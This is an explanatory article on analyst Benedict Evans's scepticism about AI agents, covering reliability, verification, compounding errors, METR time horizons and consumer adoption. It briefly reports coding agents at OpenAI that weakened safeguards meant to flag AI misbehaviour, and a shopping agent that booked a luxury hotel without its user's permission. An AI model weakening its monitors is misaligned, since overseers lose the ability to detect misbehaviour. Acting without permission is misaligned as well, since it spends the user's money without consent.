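# Benedict Evans's doubts about AI agents and autonomous assistants

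## Who Evans is and what he is doubting

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst who in 2024 and 2025 questioned one of the AI industry's main commercial hopes, that people and companies would soon hand whole tasks to AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses tools such as a web browser over many steps to reach a goal set by the user. For example, an agent would be expected to book a hotel in Lisbon, where a chatbot would only list some. Evans often said the underlying technology was remarkable, but he doubted whether anyone could rely on work that is mostly right. He also asked which tasks people would delegate and how an impressive demonstration becomes something they use every week.

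Evans studied history at university and came to technology through telecoms. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on tech and the unpredictability of prediction with Benedict Evans* (February 2022), he recalled starting at an investment bank during the dot-com bubble as a sell-side equity analyst, writing research on listed companies for the bank's clients. He covered European telecoms, according to Bloomberg's *Benedict Evans Talks About the Tech Bubble* (2018), and also worked in strategy and business development for Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal. At the beginning of 2014 he joined Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026) lists his role there as partner and analyst. He left around the start of 2020 and has worked for himself since.

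Evans's weekly newsletter goes to nearly 200,000 people, and twice a year he publishes a long slide presentation on where technology is heading, which he collects on his site under *Presentations*. He gave the November 2026 presentation, "AI Questions", at the Slush conference in Helsinki. The title fits his description of his job in *What matters in tech?*, where he wrote that it mostly means "trying to work out what questions to ask".

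### Agents and the launches of 2025

The word "agent" was loosely defined when the products arrived. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in his blog post *Introducing Operator*, called the term notoriously vague and recorded the definition Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered at the launch: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." By September, Willison (2025), in *Thursday, 18th September 2025*, thought engineers might finally agree closely enough on its meaning for the word to be useful. The hope for agents is much older than language models. In a 1984 interview included in the same day's entries, Steve Jobs expected computers to start maturing into agents in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

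Altman's definition describes what the customer gets, while Evans described how the system works. In his January 2025 essay *Are better models better?*, he pictured an "agentic" system as a language model directing ordinary programs. For example, the model could tell a company's SAP system which queries to run, perhaps while the user watches. He added that this might be the next big thing or might be forgotten in six months.

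OpenAI then released three such products in six months.

- On January 23, 2025 it launched Operator, which works from screenshots of web pages and clicks, types and scrolls in its own browser to fill in forms or order groceries; OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a research preview for US subscribers to the Pro plan.
- On February 2, 2025 it launched deep research, its "next agent" in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which searches the web for five to thirty minutes and writes a report with citations.
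- On July 17, 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), joined the other two and gave the model a virtual computer of its own.

OpenAI did not claim that any of these systems was reliable. It trained Operator to hand control back to the user for logins and payments, and ChatGPT agent to ask permission before a purchase. It wrote that deep research sometimes invented facts and often failed to convey how uncertain an answer was, and that it expected these faults to improve quickly. But Evans, who had found a wrong figure in OpenAI's own sample report, thought that fewer errors would not help a person who still could not tell where the errors were.

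### The AI maximalist view

Evans's June 2024 essay *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism*, published some months before these launches, describes the view he doubts. It uses the name "AI Maximalist" for the belief that general-purpose chatbots, able to handle images as well as text and to coordinate several agents, will take over broad classes of complicated, many-step work that now needs lots of specially written software. AI Maximalists also expect the chatbot to automate complex tasks that no software could do before, and to do all of this through one interface. Their slogan is that software is dead and a prompt replaces it. "I'm skeptical about this", Evans wrote.

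The belief is that language models will automate work that no program could previously do, and that one product will do all of it. A person can accept the first part and still deny the second. The belief also depends heavily on agents. A chatbot that only answers questions cannot replace an expenses system, because somebody still has to file the expenses.

Evans challenged the maximalist view with what he called the single core question about generative AI, which is whether it is a general-purpose tool or a technology that companies build into their own products. If it is a general-purpose tool, one product from one company does the work of hundreds of programs from hundreds of companies. If it is a technology, like a database, it lets those companies add features to the programs they already sell, which is the outcome Apple had just bet on.

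His best illustration comes from another essay of the same month, *Building AI products*. The electric motor is a general-purpose technology, but people buy it as part of a drill, a washing machine or a blender. Computers follow a similar pattern. One machine replaced the typewriter, the calculator and the music player, but each of those functions still reaches the user as a separate piece of software, and few people write letters in Excel. Evans conceded that language models might break the pattern and absorb every layer of software, which is why some people find them exciting, but he did not think they could do it yet. In January 2025 he pointed out that the many startups building single-purpose products on top of language models were in effect betting that the models would not generalise completely, because a model that did would leave them nothing to sell.

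The two answers are less exclusive than they sound. In Evans's sketch of an agent, the model gives instructions to SAP, which keeps running underneath. Hundreds of programs could survive this way even if their users stopped opening them. Whether the maximalists would then be right depends on whether their claim is about the software that exists or the screen people look at, and Evans's definition covers both.

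### Deterministic software and probabilistic systems

Most of Evans's doubts rest on one technical distinction. In January 2025 he asked ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The published census figure is 21,982. Anyone who loads the census table into a database and looks up elevator operators in 1980 will get that number every time. This kind of software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, and the answer is correct as long as the table is.

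A language model on its own uses statistical patterns learned from a huge amount of text to produce what a good answer would probably look like, rather than looking up a figure in a table. Evans calls such a system probabilistic. When he asked ChatGPT for a specific figure, it gave him one with no source, and it was wrong. He pointed it to the census and got a different wrong figure. He uploaded the document, then explained where to look in it, and neither step helped. He was most bothered that he could only discover the errors by doing the work himself.

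The same property is harmless, or even desirable, in other uses. In *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment* (2022), written within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Evans imagined asking for a famous scene from *Alien* as Wes Anderson might direct it. Nobody would mind if the result were only 92% accurate and got Sigourney Weaver's hair wrong. But a contract or some JavaScript that is 98% correct may fail completely because of the other 2%. He sorted requests into those with no wrong answers, those where the answer can be roughly right, and those where it can only be exactly right or wrong.

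"Deterministic" is a slightly awkward word for what Evans means, which is that a person using a database can know in advance which kinds of question it will answer correctly, and can trace a bad answer to its cause. A deterministic system can still be wrong, as a database with a typing error in it is. Engineers can also make a language model's output more or less repeatable by setting it to choose the likeliest next word every time, but it will then repeat its mistakes. Evans also overstated the break with the past when he wrote, in *20 July 2025*, an issue of his newsletter, that all previous software was deterministic. His own 2022 essay describes how the machine learning of the decade before had already turned logic problems into statistics problems. Spam filters and photo search had error rates long before ChatGPT. People tolerated them because a misfiled email or a missed photograph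 seldom does much harm, which supports his larger point about choosing the right use.

Agents are models with tools. An agent can open the census file, run a search and copy out the cell, so the number comes from a deterministic program rather than from the model. The model still has to choose the file and work out what the user meant, and it can get either wrong. Evans recognised this arrangement as one of two possible remedies; the other is to put the model inside ordinary software that limits what it can do.

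Evans declined to guess whether better models would close the gap by themselves. In *Benedict Evans*, an early 2024 interview with the marketing magazine Contagious, he described a generated picture of a car with two steering wheels. He explained that the model had no concept of a car and had only learned which shapes turn up in roughly which places. He said models might improve until only one picture in a million had the extra wheel and nobody cared, and something like real understanding might emerge along the way. Or progress might flatten out until somebody found a new theory. He contrasted this uncertainty with the iPhone in 2007, when people could see that the screen would get better and that faster networks were coming.

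### Infinite interns

Evans describes what such a system is good for as "infinite interns", a phrase he first used for the earlier wave of machine learning. In his 2022 essay, he wrote that any intern can listen to a customer service call and hear that the customer is angry, but no company can get interns to listen to a hundred million calls. Machine learning makes that possible. He later told Contagious that you could train a dog to do the intern's task. In a second version of the comparison, the company has one intern with superhuman speed and memory, who notices a previously unknown pattern after listening to 300 million calls. For generative AI, he has also used a less flattering comparison, a ten-year-old who has read every book in the library and repeats them slightly garbled, without realising that Jonathan Swift was joking.

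Evans's comparison of AI to interns has stuck. He told Contagious that a million interns could come up with a thousand slogans in ten minutes, and that the list would be fantastically useful even though you couldn't send it straight to the client. In this comparison, labour becomes nearly free, but somebody has to check the work. In January 2025 he said that some of the work from a hundred interns would be bad, but checking it would still beat doing everything from scratch.

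The intern comparison works less well when the user knows no more than the intern. A partner in a law firm can read a junior's draft and see what is missing, but a person asking an AI about an unfamiliar field cannot. Evans concluded that he could not use a language model at all for such questions when a wrong answer would matter. The kinds of mistakes also differ. In July 2025 he observed that junior lawyers make plenty of mistakes but don't invent citations. A supervisor's sense of where a tired graduate will slip is not much help with errors that can appear anywhere in fluent, confident prose.

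### How far "skeptic" fits

Evans, when asked for his most controversial opinion about AI, said he was a centrist. In Farnam Street's podcast interview *Benedict Evans*, he called AI "the biggest thing since the iPhone", but *only* that. He was disagreeing with people who compare it to electricity, the industrial revolution, or computing as a whole. His base case is that AI is a platform shift, a change in what the tech industry builds on. In *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) counts one every ten or fifteen years: mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones, and now generative AI. In that case, new companies build on it for a decade or so, jobs and productivity change about as much as they did in the earlier shifts, and then "it'll just be software".

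That is a large claim, and it rests on four precedents. Evans knows the risk of arguing from precedent. He told the McKinsey Global Institute in 2022 that people had once looked at the iPhone, remembered how Windows beat the Mac, and wrongly concluded that Apple would lose again. His own remark about the iPhone's predictable future also weakens his argument. If nobody knows the limits of language models the way engineers knew the limits of phones, then the history of phones is a weaker guide to how far the models will go, in either direction.

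"Skeptic" therefore describes Evans's attitude to the maximalist view, where he used the word himself, and to some of the talk about artificial general intelligence, which reminded him of crypto enthusiasts agreeing with each other. The word fits badly elsewhere. After ChatGPT gave him a mostly wrong account of how to apply for an Indian visa, he wrote in *Building AI products* that people who took such failures as proof that the technology was useless had misunderstood it. His first comment on ChatGPT agent was "This is magic", and he then asked what it meant for a demonstration to get 98% of the numbers right. In *The Deep Research problem*, from February 2025, he reckoned that Deep Research could turn a couple of days' work into a couple of hours for someone who knew the subject well enough to fix the mistakes. He wrote there that he preferred "exploring puzzlement" to the easier options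 of saying that these systems are amazing and improving or dismissing them as the biggest waste of money since NFTs.

In *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks*, Evans (2025) compared the state of AI to the web in 1997, when everybody could see that it was big but not how it would work. In a May 2026 presentation, Evans (2026) offered "a provisional thesis" and acknowledged that its answers might be wrong even if the questions were right.

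Evans raises some of his doubts as questions, which can't be proven false, but he has also made claims that evidence can count against. In February 2025 he wrote that, outside coding and marketing, the AI labs had no product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a need so well that many people keep using it. In July he wrote that the error rate would probably keep falling but would not go away.

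## Can work that is mostly right be relied on?

OpenAI's product page for Deep Research included a sample report on the smartphone market, which Evans knows well. In February 2025 he checked one number in it. A table put Japan at 69% iOS (iPhones) and 31% Android, citing Statcounter and Statista.

Evans would have corrected an intern for using either Statcounter or Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because iPhone owners use their phones more. Statista republishes other companies' data, so he thought citing it was like citing a Google search. The table's 69% figure for Japan also didn't match either source. Statcounter hadn't shown that figure in over a year, and Statista's data came from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, whose figures were 63% Android and 36% iOS, nearly the reverse of the table. Evans also found a Japanese regulator's survey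 of phones in use, which came to about 53% Android and 47% iOS.

Compiling such a table takes two kinds of work. The first is deciding which source to trust and what "adoption" means, since it could mean sales, phones in use, share of usage or spending on apps. Evans thinks language models are good at guessing what a person probably wants, which ordinary software does badly. The second is copying out the right number, which a database does reliably and Deep Research did not.

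The human sources disagreed too. Kantar's figure for the iPhone was 11 points below the regulator's, so an intern who copied it correctly would still have been wrong. Evans also noticed that Kantar's numbers jumped by up to 20 points from month to month, which is odd for a count of phones that people keep for years. Deep Research was 22 points too high, and a reader who followed its citations would not have found its number. One number can't establish an error rate, and Evans chose this one because it was easy to check, but it came from a report that OpenAI had picked as an advertisement.

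### Why fewer errors might not help

Evans's argument from this example goes roughly as follows.

1. Some answers are simply right or wrong.
2. If a table of such answers has errors in unknown places, the user must check every entry.
3. Checking every entry takes about as long as compiling the table.
4. So a lower error rate doesn't help until it reaches zero, and nobody knows whether it can.

Evans had set out the first premise in *Are better models better?* a month earlier. He wrote that a newer image generator makes better pictures and that anyone can fix a poor draft email, but that many dull office tasks have a result that is "right or not right".

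The premise holds for a single figure, but people use figures for a purpose. Somebody who wants to know whether Android leads in Japan would still get the right answer if the iPhone's share were given as 45% instead of 47%, but the 69% in OpenAI's table would have misled them. The size of mistakes matters as well as their number, and an accuracy percentage usually leaves out size.

The second premise is too strong, because a person can check a sample. Suppose a model extracts 10,000 figures from a set of company reports. If an analyst checks 60 of them at random and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the figures are wrong. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 checks with no mistakes. Sampling is far less work than checking all 10,000, and it is good enough for estimating an average. But it doesn't find the remaining errors, so it isn't enough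 for a tax return in which every line has to be right.

Warnings from the model could also narrow the search for errors by showing users which entries to check first. When Evans asked Claude, Anthropic's model, the elevator question, it declined to answer and warned that it would probably make something up. He concluded that language models are bad at identifying when they are wrong but very good at identifying when they would *probably* be wrong. Deep Research was poorly suited to this approach, since OpenAI had admitted that the tool often failed to convey its uncertainty.

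The conclusion about zero errors does not follow, because errors could become rare enough that most tables contain none. Evans considered small improvements, asking whether the next model would raise an 85% correct table to 85.5% or 91%, and wrote, "If there are mistakes in the table, it doesn't matter how many there are". If errors are independent, a table of 40 numbers has about a 2% chance of being entirely correct when each number is 91% likely to be right, and a 99.6% chance when each is 99.99% likely to be right. Evans had allowed in January that models might converge on 99.99%, and that it might then not matter whether they understood anything.

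The acceptable error rate depends on what a mistake costs. If checking an entry costs C and an undetected error costs L, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is greater than C/L. With a $5 check and a $1,000 mistake, the threshold is 0.5%, so an analyst should check everything from a model that is wrong 9% of the time and nothing from one that is wrong 0.01% of the time. If a wrong number could lose a $10 million deal, the threshold falls to one in two million. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2026) similarly argues that the frequency and severity of defects in code written by agents together determine who can use an agent, and that everybody can when both are low enough.

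People already accept such risks from each other. The evaluation nonprofit METR hired skilled professionals to attempt its test tasks, and they succeeded only about half the time on those that took around an hour and a half. Evans recognises that people's tolerance for failure depends partly on what they expect. In the January essay he recalled a Motorola executive's complaint that people who dropped an iPod blamed themselves when it broke, but people who dropped a phone with the same kind of hard drive blamed the manufacturer. After fifty years of computing, people expect computers to be right, and he asked what they might get in return for giving that up.

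Evans makes a stronger point about what users know. They can't apply a threshold without a fair idea of how often the system goes wrong on their particular task, and a vendor's average seldom provides one. In July, Evans (2025) compared the "98% of the numbers" from OpenAI's demonstration with Anthropic's claim of "83% accuracy on complex financial modelling tasks" and asked what either meant. A spreadsheet of 500 numbers that is 98% correct has ten wrong ones, and if one of them is the growth rate at the top of a forecast, everything that depends on it is wrong too. The 83% might mean that one financial model in six is useless or that every model is about a sixth wrong, and a bank would need different precautions in each case.

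### Verification leverage

In the same column, Evans proposes a better test than the error rate alone. He calls it "leveraging verification", and it compares how long a person would take to do the job with how long they would take to check the model's version. A video shot might take days to make, but a viewer spots a problem in it instantly, so the leverage is high. If a model collects data from a 500-page PDF, someone has to check every number against the document, which may take almost as long as collecting the data by hand. Evans was frustrated that OpenAI kept demonstrating tasks like the second.

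He applied the idea to law firms as well. If a firm replaced its junior associates with models, its partners would spend much more of their expensive time checking the models' work. He wondered whether it would be better for the firm to give the models to the associates and let them do the checking.

The leverage a model gives on a task depends partly on how easy its output is to check. If the model gives the page and line for each number it takes from the PDF, the checker can turn straight to it instead of searching 500 pages. These references don't reveal figures the model missed, and they help only if they are usable. Evans traced a Deep Research citation through Statista to Kantar, which shows how slow a bad reference can be to check.

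Automatic tests can raise the leverage much further. A programmer with a good set of tests can check a thousand lines of new code in seconds, and check them again after every change. Evans had already said that software was an early success for generative AI partly because its mistakes are easy to test for. But somebody has to write the tests, and they may miss mistakes.

Developers can also improve models more readily on tasks that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can tell success from failure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's November 2026 tests included some of that harder work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's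 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Error rates are therefore likely to fall fastest on tasks that were already easy to check, so Evans's 2025 distinction also helps predict where models will improve.

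In his examples, somebody can check the output before it has any effect. That is true of a spreadsheet, but an agent can send an email or delete a file before anyone checks, and finding the mistake an hour later may not undo it. ChatGPT agent deals with this by asking permission before a purchase, but this interrupts the user. Agents can also interfere with the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

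### Errors over many steps

Evans's argument is about whether an answer is right. A separate argument applies to agents in particular, because they take many steps and can go wrong at any of them. Evans does not make this second argument in *Are better models better?*, *The Deep Research problem* or the July 2025 column, but other writers do. Benson (2024), in *How to reason about agent performance*, called "being right many times in a row" the core challenge for agents, and Kowal, in *Compound failure*, expressed it as a multiplication.

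If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step finishes a 50-step task without error only about 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 95% of the time. This is almost the opposite of Evans's claim that small improvements don't help, because a gain that looks trivial on a single answer makes the agent more than twice as likely to complete the task.

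The formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but an agent may click the wrong link, see the wrong page and go back. If an agent that gets 98% of its steps right repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps have an unrepaired error, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to about 90%. Kowal objects that this assumes the part of the system that checks is more reliable than the part that makes the errors. The checker doesn't have to be more reliable, because one that catches only half the mistakes still raises the chance to about 61%, as long as it doesn't spoil good work. Checking can also be easier than doing, as when a program crashes and displays the line at fault.

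Steps may also fail together. An agent might misunderstand 2% of its tasks, get every step of those wrong, and make no mistakes on the others. Its steps would be 98% reliable on average, as before, but it would complete 98% of its tasks. The average success rate of a step is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent will complete its tasks.

Kowal recommends that small businesses have a person check the work at intervals, so that errors don't carry through the whole chain. Many companies do this. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* cites research by a group including Stanford and Berkeley, which found that 68% of deployed agents run for no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step has a 98% chance of success, all ten succeed about 82% of the time.

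### How long a task can agents finish?

METR measures whole tasks, which avoids having to count steps. It first estimates how long skilled people take to do each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are in terms of the time people need, and the agent usually works several times faster.

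In March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But few people would rely on an assistant that fails half the time, and a company deciding whether to stop checking an assistant's work would want to know its 99% horizon.

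METR doesn't publish one, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) offered a way to estimate it. He found that METR's early results fitted a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

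In this model, the horizon at success rate q is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(q)/ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this gives:

| Success rate required | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

These are estimates from Ord's formula, not measurements. The formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of a little under seven hours.

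The table partly supports Evans, since an agent that can often finish three days' work may be dependable only for jobs of under half an hour. It also counts against his claim that progress misses the point. If every horizon doubles at the same pace, which METR expects, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours after about six doublings, or less than two years at 3.6 months each. Ord estimated the lag at about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months.

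Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They were 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where the prediction was about 6%. People may be better at repairing earlier errors, but Ord noted that mixing strong and weak performers in one graph could produce the same pattern.

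Evidence from METR suggests that an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks are in the first group can rely on the agent for those, even though it succeeds only about half the time overall. This is harder with one-off jobs, where there is no record to learn from.

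The 23-minute figure is also less precise than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so a slight change in the success rate could move the horizon a long way within that range. Even the 50% figures are rough. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for systematic errors in the human times, the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in every variation, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

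Results from work inside an AI company are more modest than those from METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how its researchers used coding agents. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks without human help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, ranging from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

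Those rates suggest a 50% horizon of around three hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, estimating that horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee would finish the same job sooner. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and it has found that agents do worse when the work is messier. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

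OpenAI's researchers find agents worth using on long tasks even though the agents fail more than half the time, and the researchers often step in to help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that over the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. These users are experts who can recognise a bad result, and Evans thought Deep Research would save him days when he could do the same.

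## Which tasks would people hand over?

Evans thinks most people would struggle to think of work to give an agent, though OpenAI's researchers can do so easily. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, an essay from May 2025, he estimated that 5% to 15% of people found a use for a chatbot every day. At least twice as many knew how to use one but found it useful only about once a week. Adoption had reached 30% in two years, faster than for PCs or smartphones, but he thought the comparison favored chatbots because anyone can open a website without first buying a thousand-dollar device.

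In his November 2025 presentation, Evans put ChatGPT at 800 million weekly users, about 5% of them paying, and asked why OpenAI announced weekly rather than daily users. By February 2026, when he published *How will OpenAI compete?*, the number was 800 to 900 million. OpenAI had also released figures showing that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans calculated that this was fewer than three a day and described usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep".

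Evans then assumed that these people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but the message count doesn't establish this. A thousand messages a year is about 19 a week, so someone who sends five at a sitting would use ChatGPT almost four times a week. The other 20% would be at least 160 million people, if the share holds for all weekly users. Message counts also become a worse measure of use as agents improve, because one message can start an hour's work. Daily use is a natural test for a social network, which depends on attention, but people can value an accountant they phone twice a year. Evans answers that the industry promised to transform how people use computers, and that a product hasn't changed people's lives if they can't think of a use for it on an average day.

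### The capability gap

OpenAI uses the term "capability gap" for the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans told Stratechery in February 2026 that this used to be called "not having product-market fit".

The two sides agree that people use little of what the models offer, but disagree about whose problem that is. If there is only a capability gap, the product works and its users haven't caught up. Evans thinks entrepreneurs have to find the uses for a technology. He made a similar complaint in October 2023, which Willison reproduces in *5 posts tagged "benedict-evans"*. ChatGPT lets people ask for anything, Evans wrote, but they have to remember what they wanted to do and how they did it last week, much as they did with typed commands before graphical menus. Unlike a menu, an empty text box doesn't show what a program can do. When OpenAI launched its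 web browser, Atlas, Evans (2025), in *26 October 2025*, saw little in it to solve "the elemental LLM problem that you have to think of what to ask". The first two demonstrations were searching Google Docs and writing code.

OpenAI hoped that advertising would pay for giving its best models to people who don't subscribe, and that better models would make them use ChatGPT more. Evans doubted that a better model would help somebody who couldn't think of anything to ask it this week. If he is right, most of the growth should come from new products made for particular jobs, rather than from the same people using the same chatbot more as the models improve.

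Product-market fit is a matter of degree, however, and Evans had made exceptions for coding and marketing. In May 2025 he also acknowledged that people might need time to change their habits, and that looking for one decisive use might be a mistake. When he was a telecoms analyst in 2000, people kept asking him what the killer app for 3G would be, and it turned out to be having the internet in your pocket.

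### Why a lawyer might not see the task

Evans explains the problem most fully in *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026). He repeats an old joke that an engineer will spend an hour building a tool to automate a ten-minute task. AI cuts the hour to five minutes, which is intoxicating for people who like building tools, but most people don't like building them. In his example, a great matrimonial lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, not about what legal discovery software could do, and so may overlook even an obvious task worth automating. Some companies therefore use "forward-deployed engineers", who walk around a customer's office looking for such tasks. Other tasks are harder to find because they are hidden inside something else. Evans also points out that people's first reaction to many products they now use daily was "Why would I want that?"

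Suppose the lawyer's client suspects that her husband moved money out of reach before the divorce. Somebody has to go through three years of statements from six accounts and list the large, unexplained transfers. Even a lawyer with no interest in software can see that this is a task, because a paralegal already does it, and the lawyer could give an agent the same instructions. Evans mentions that a model might do a task directly instead of building a tool for it, but his argument is mostly about tools. It is weaker against agents, at least for people used to delegating. Whether the lawyer saves any time depends on how long it takes to check the list.

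The argument is stronger for work that nobody has identified as a task. The same lawyer might spend half an hour a day answering clients who ring to ask when their hearing is, and think of this as looking after them. An engineer watching would suggest automatic updates. The lawyer might never have thought of asking for them, or might object, correctly, that clients mention what is really worrying them during those calls. Many employees have never had a paralegal or an assistant, so they have less practice than a lawyer at giving instructions for part of their work.

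### Buying a winter coat

Evans told Stratechery that nobody can go to Amazon or Google, type "I want a new winter coat" and get a remotely personal answer. In *8 March 2026* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that an assistant should in theory be able to look at his Instagram feed and order some coats that would work in a New York winter and freshen up his look. That assistant would need to know a lot about him, and the information is scattered.

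| What the assistant needs to know | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|
| Size, and which brands run small | Retailers, from purchases and returns |
| Taste | Instagram, from what the buyer looks at |
| Weather and time spent outdoors | The buyer's phone |
| Budget | The buyer and, roughly, the bank |
| Why the buyer wants a new coat | The buyer |

In *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks*, Evans compares the technology companies to the blind men who each feel a different part of an elephant. A phone could in theory record what its owner buys on Amazon and which pictures appear on Instagram, but not the data Meta used to choose those pictures. An agent working through the buyer's browser would have the same limitation. It would learn more as people used it, so it would learn slowly if most people seldom did.

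The "Mechanical Turk" of the title was a chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Evans compares that hidden person to Amazon's customers. Amazon recommends bubble wrap to people who buy packing tape because other customers bought both, but it doesn't understand what packing tape is. He compares this to a dog that has learned that the sound of keys often means a walk. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text about people's lives, so it might infer that the customer is moving house and suggest home insurance. Amazon probably couldn't work that out from its sales.

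A new shop normally faces a "cold start" problem, because it needs customers' data to make good recommendations and good recommendations to attract customers. Evans suggests that it could "rent the cold start" by using a general model that already has this kind of knowledge. For the coat, the model could work out without any sales records that someone who walks to an office in New York needs something windproof and long enough to cover a suit jacket.

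Evans recognises that this solves only part of the problem. The model still needs information about this particular buyer, perhaps from the Instagram feed. He notes that Tinder has proposed looking at users' camera rolls for a similar purpose. The model also needs data on which coats are in stock today, and old text won't include the fact that customers keep returning one of them because the sleeves are short.

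Retailers may not want to help AI agents shop. Evans (2025), in *30 November 2025*, noted that Amazon was blocking more outside shopping assistants. Amazon had sold over $65 billion of advertising in the previous twelve months, and he didn't think it wanted OpenAI to read all its product listings. Even where retailers cooperated, he expected sellers to pay for a place at the top of the agent's recommendations.

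Some people also like shopping. Evans goes to a bookshop without knowing which book he will buy, and thinks engineers in Silicon Valley don't really understand shopping as a leisure activity. When his interviewer at Stratechery joked about having a model choose his flights, Evans replied that he would have one choose his wardrobe, "because the defaults are fine". People might gladly let an agent replace a worn-out coat with the same one, but may prefer to spend an afternoon trying coats on if they want a new look.

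### The case for agents

The interviewer was Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and is much more hopeful about agents. In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, Thompson (2026) argues that agents reveal apps to be a means rather than an end. In 2013 he counted 151 apps on his phone, which did 80 jobs for him. He now has 689 and rarely opens most of them. On this view, people put up with apps to get jobs done, so apps matter less when an agent does those jobs. Fintech Brainfood's *You know that thing we did?* gives the small example of using Instinct, a startup's personal agent, to book a family pub lunch and later move it by 90 minutes. The user no longer had to think about the pub's booking form, even though the form itself hadn't improved.

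Evans replied to this in November 2025 with an argument he called the "widget fallacy". Every few years, he argued, somebody tries to replace many apps with small panels in one standard interface. These work for checking tomorrow's weather, but for longer tasks people return to the full app, because its features exist for a reason and everyone uses a different set. The comparison doesn't entirely fit agents, since a widget offers a few fixed functions and an agent can operate the whole website. It is stronger for tasks where the user has to make choices along the way, such as choosing a coat, which may involve looking at twenty, than for moving a lunch, which requires only one new time.

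Other supporters of agents think an assistant can save people from having to think of tasks at all. In *"个人AI代理"凭什么收费？*, 鲍 reports on a September 2026 podcast from Andreessen Horowitz, Evans's former firm. The guest, David Pawlan, whose website compares 122 AI assistants, thinks those that act without being asked have a large advantage. His own assistant watches the price of flights he has booked and claims a credit from the airline if the fare drops. A friend connected an agent to his garden sprinklers and a weather service, and his water bill fell by half.

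These examples are good answers to the problem of the blank text box, but they also support part of Evans's argument. Most people would never have thought of the airline credit, so somebody had to notice the opportunity and set up an agent to look for it. The examples are also easy cases because nearly everyone wants the money and the agent needs little information about its user's taste. The host, Anish Acharya, largely agreed with a remark he attributed to Thompson, that most consumers want to pass time rather than save it.

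An assistant that acts on its own can also misjudge what its user wants. In *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*, Renbarger (2026) reports that the startup founder Ilan Zerbib asked his agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury one without his permission.

### What people bought in late 2026

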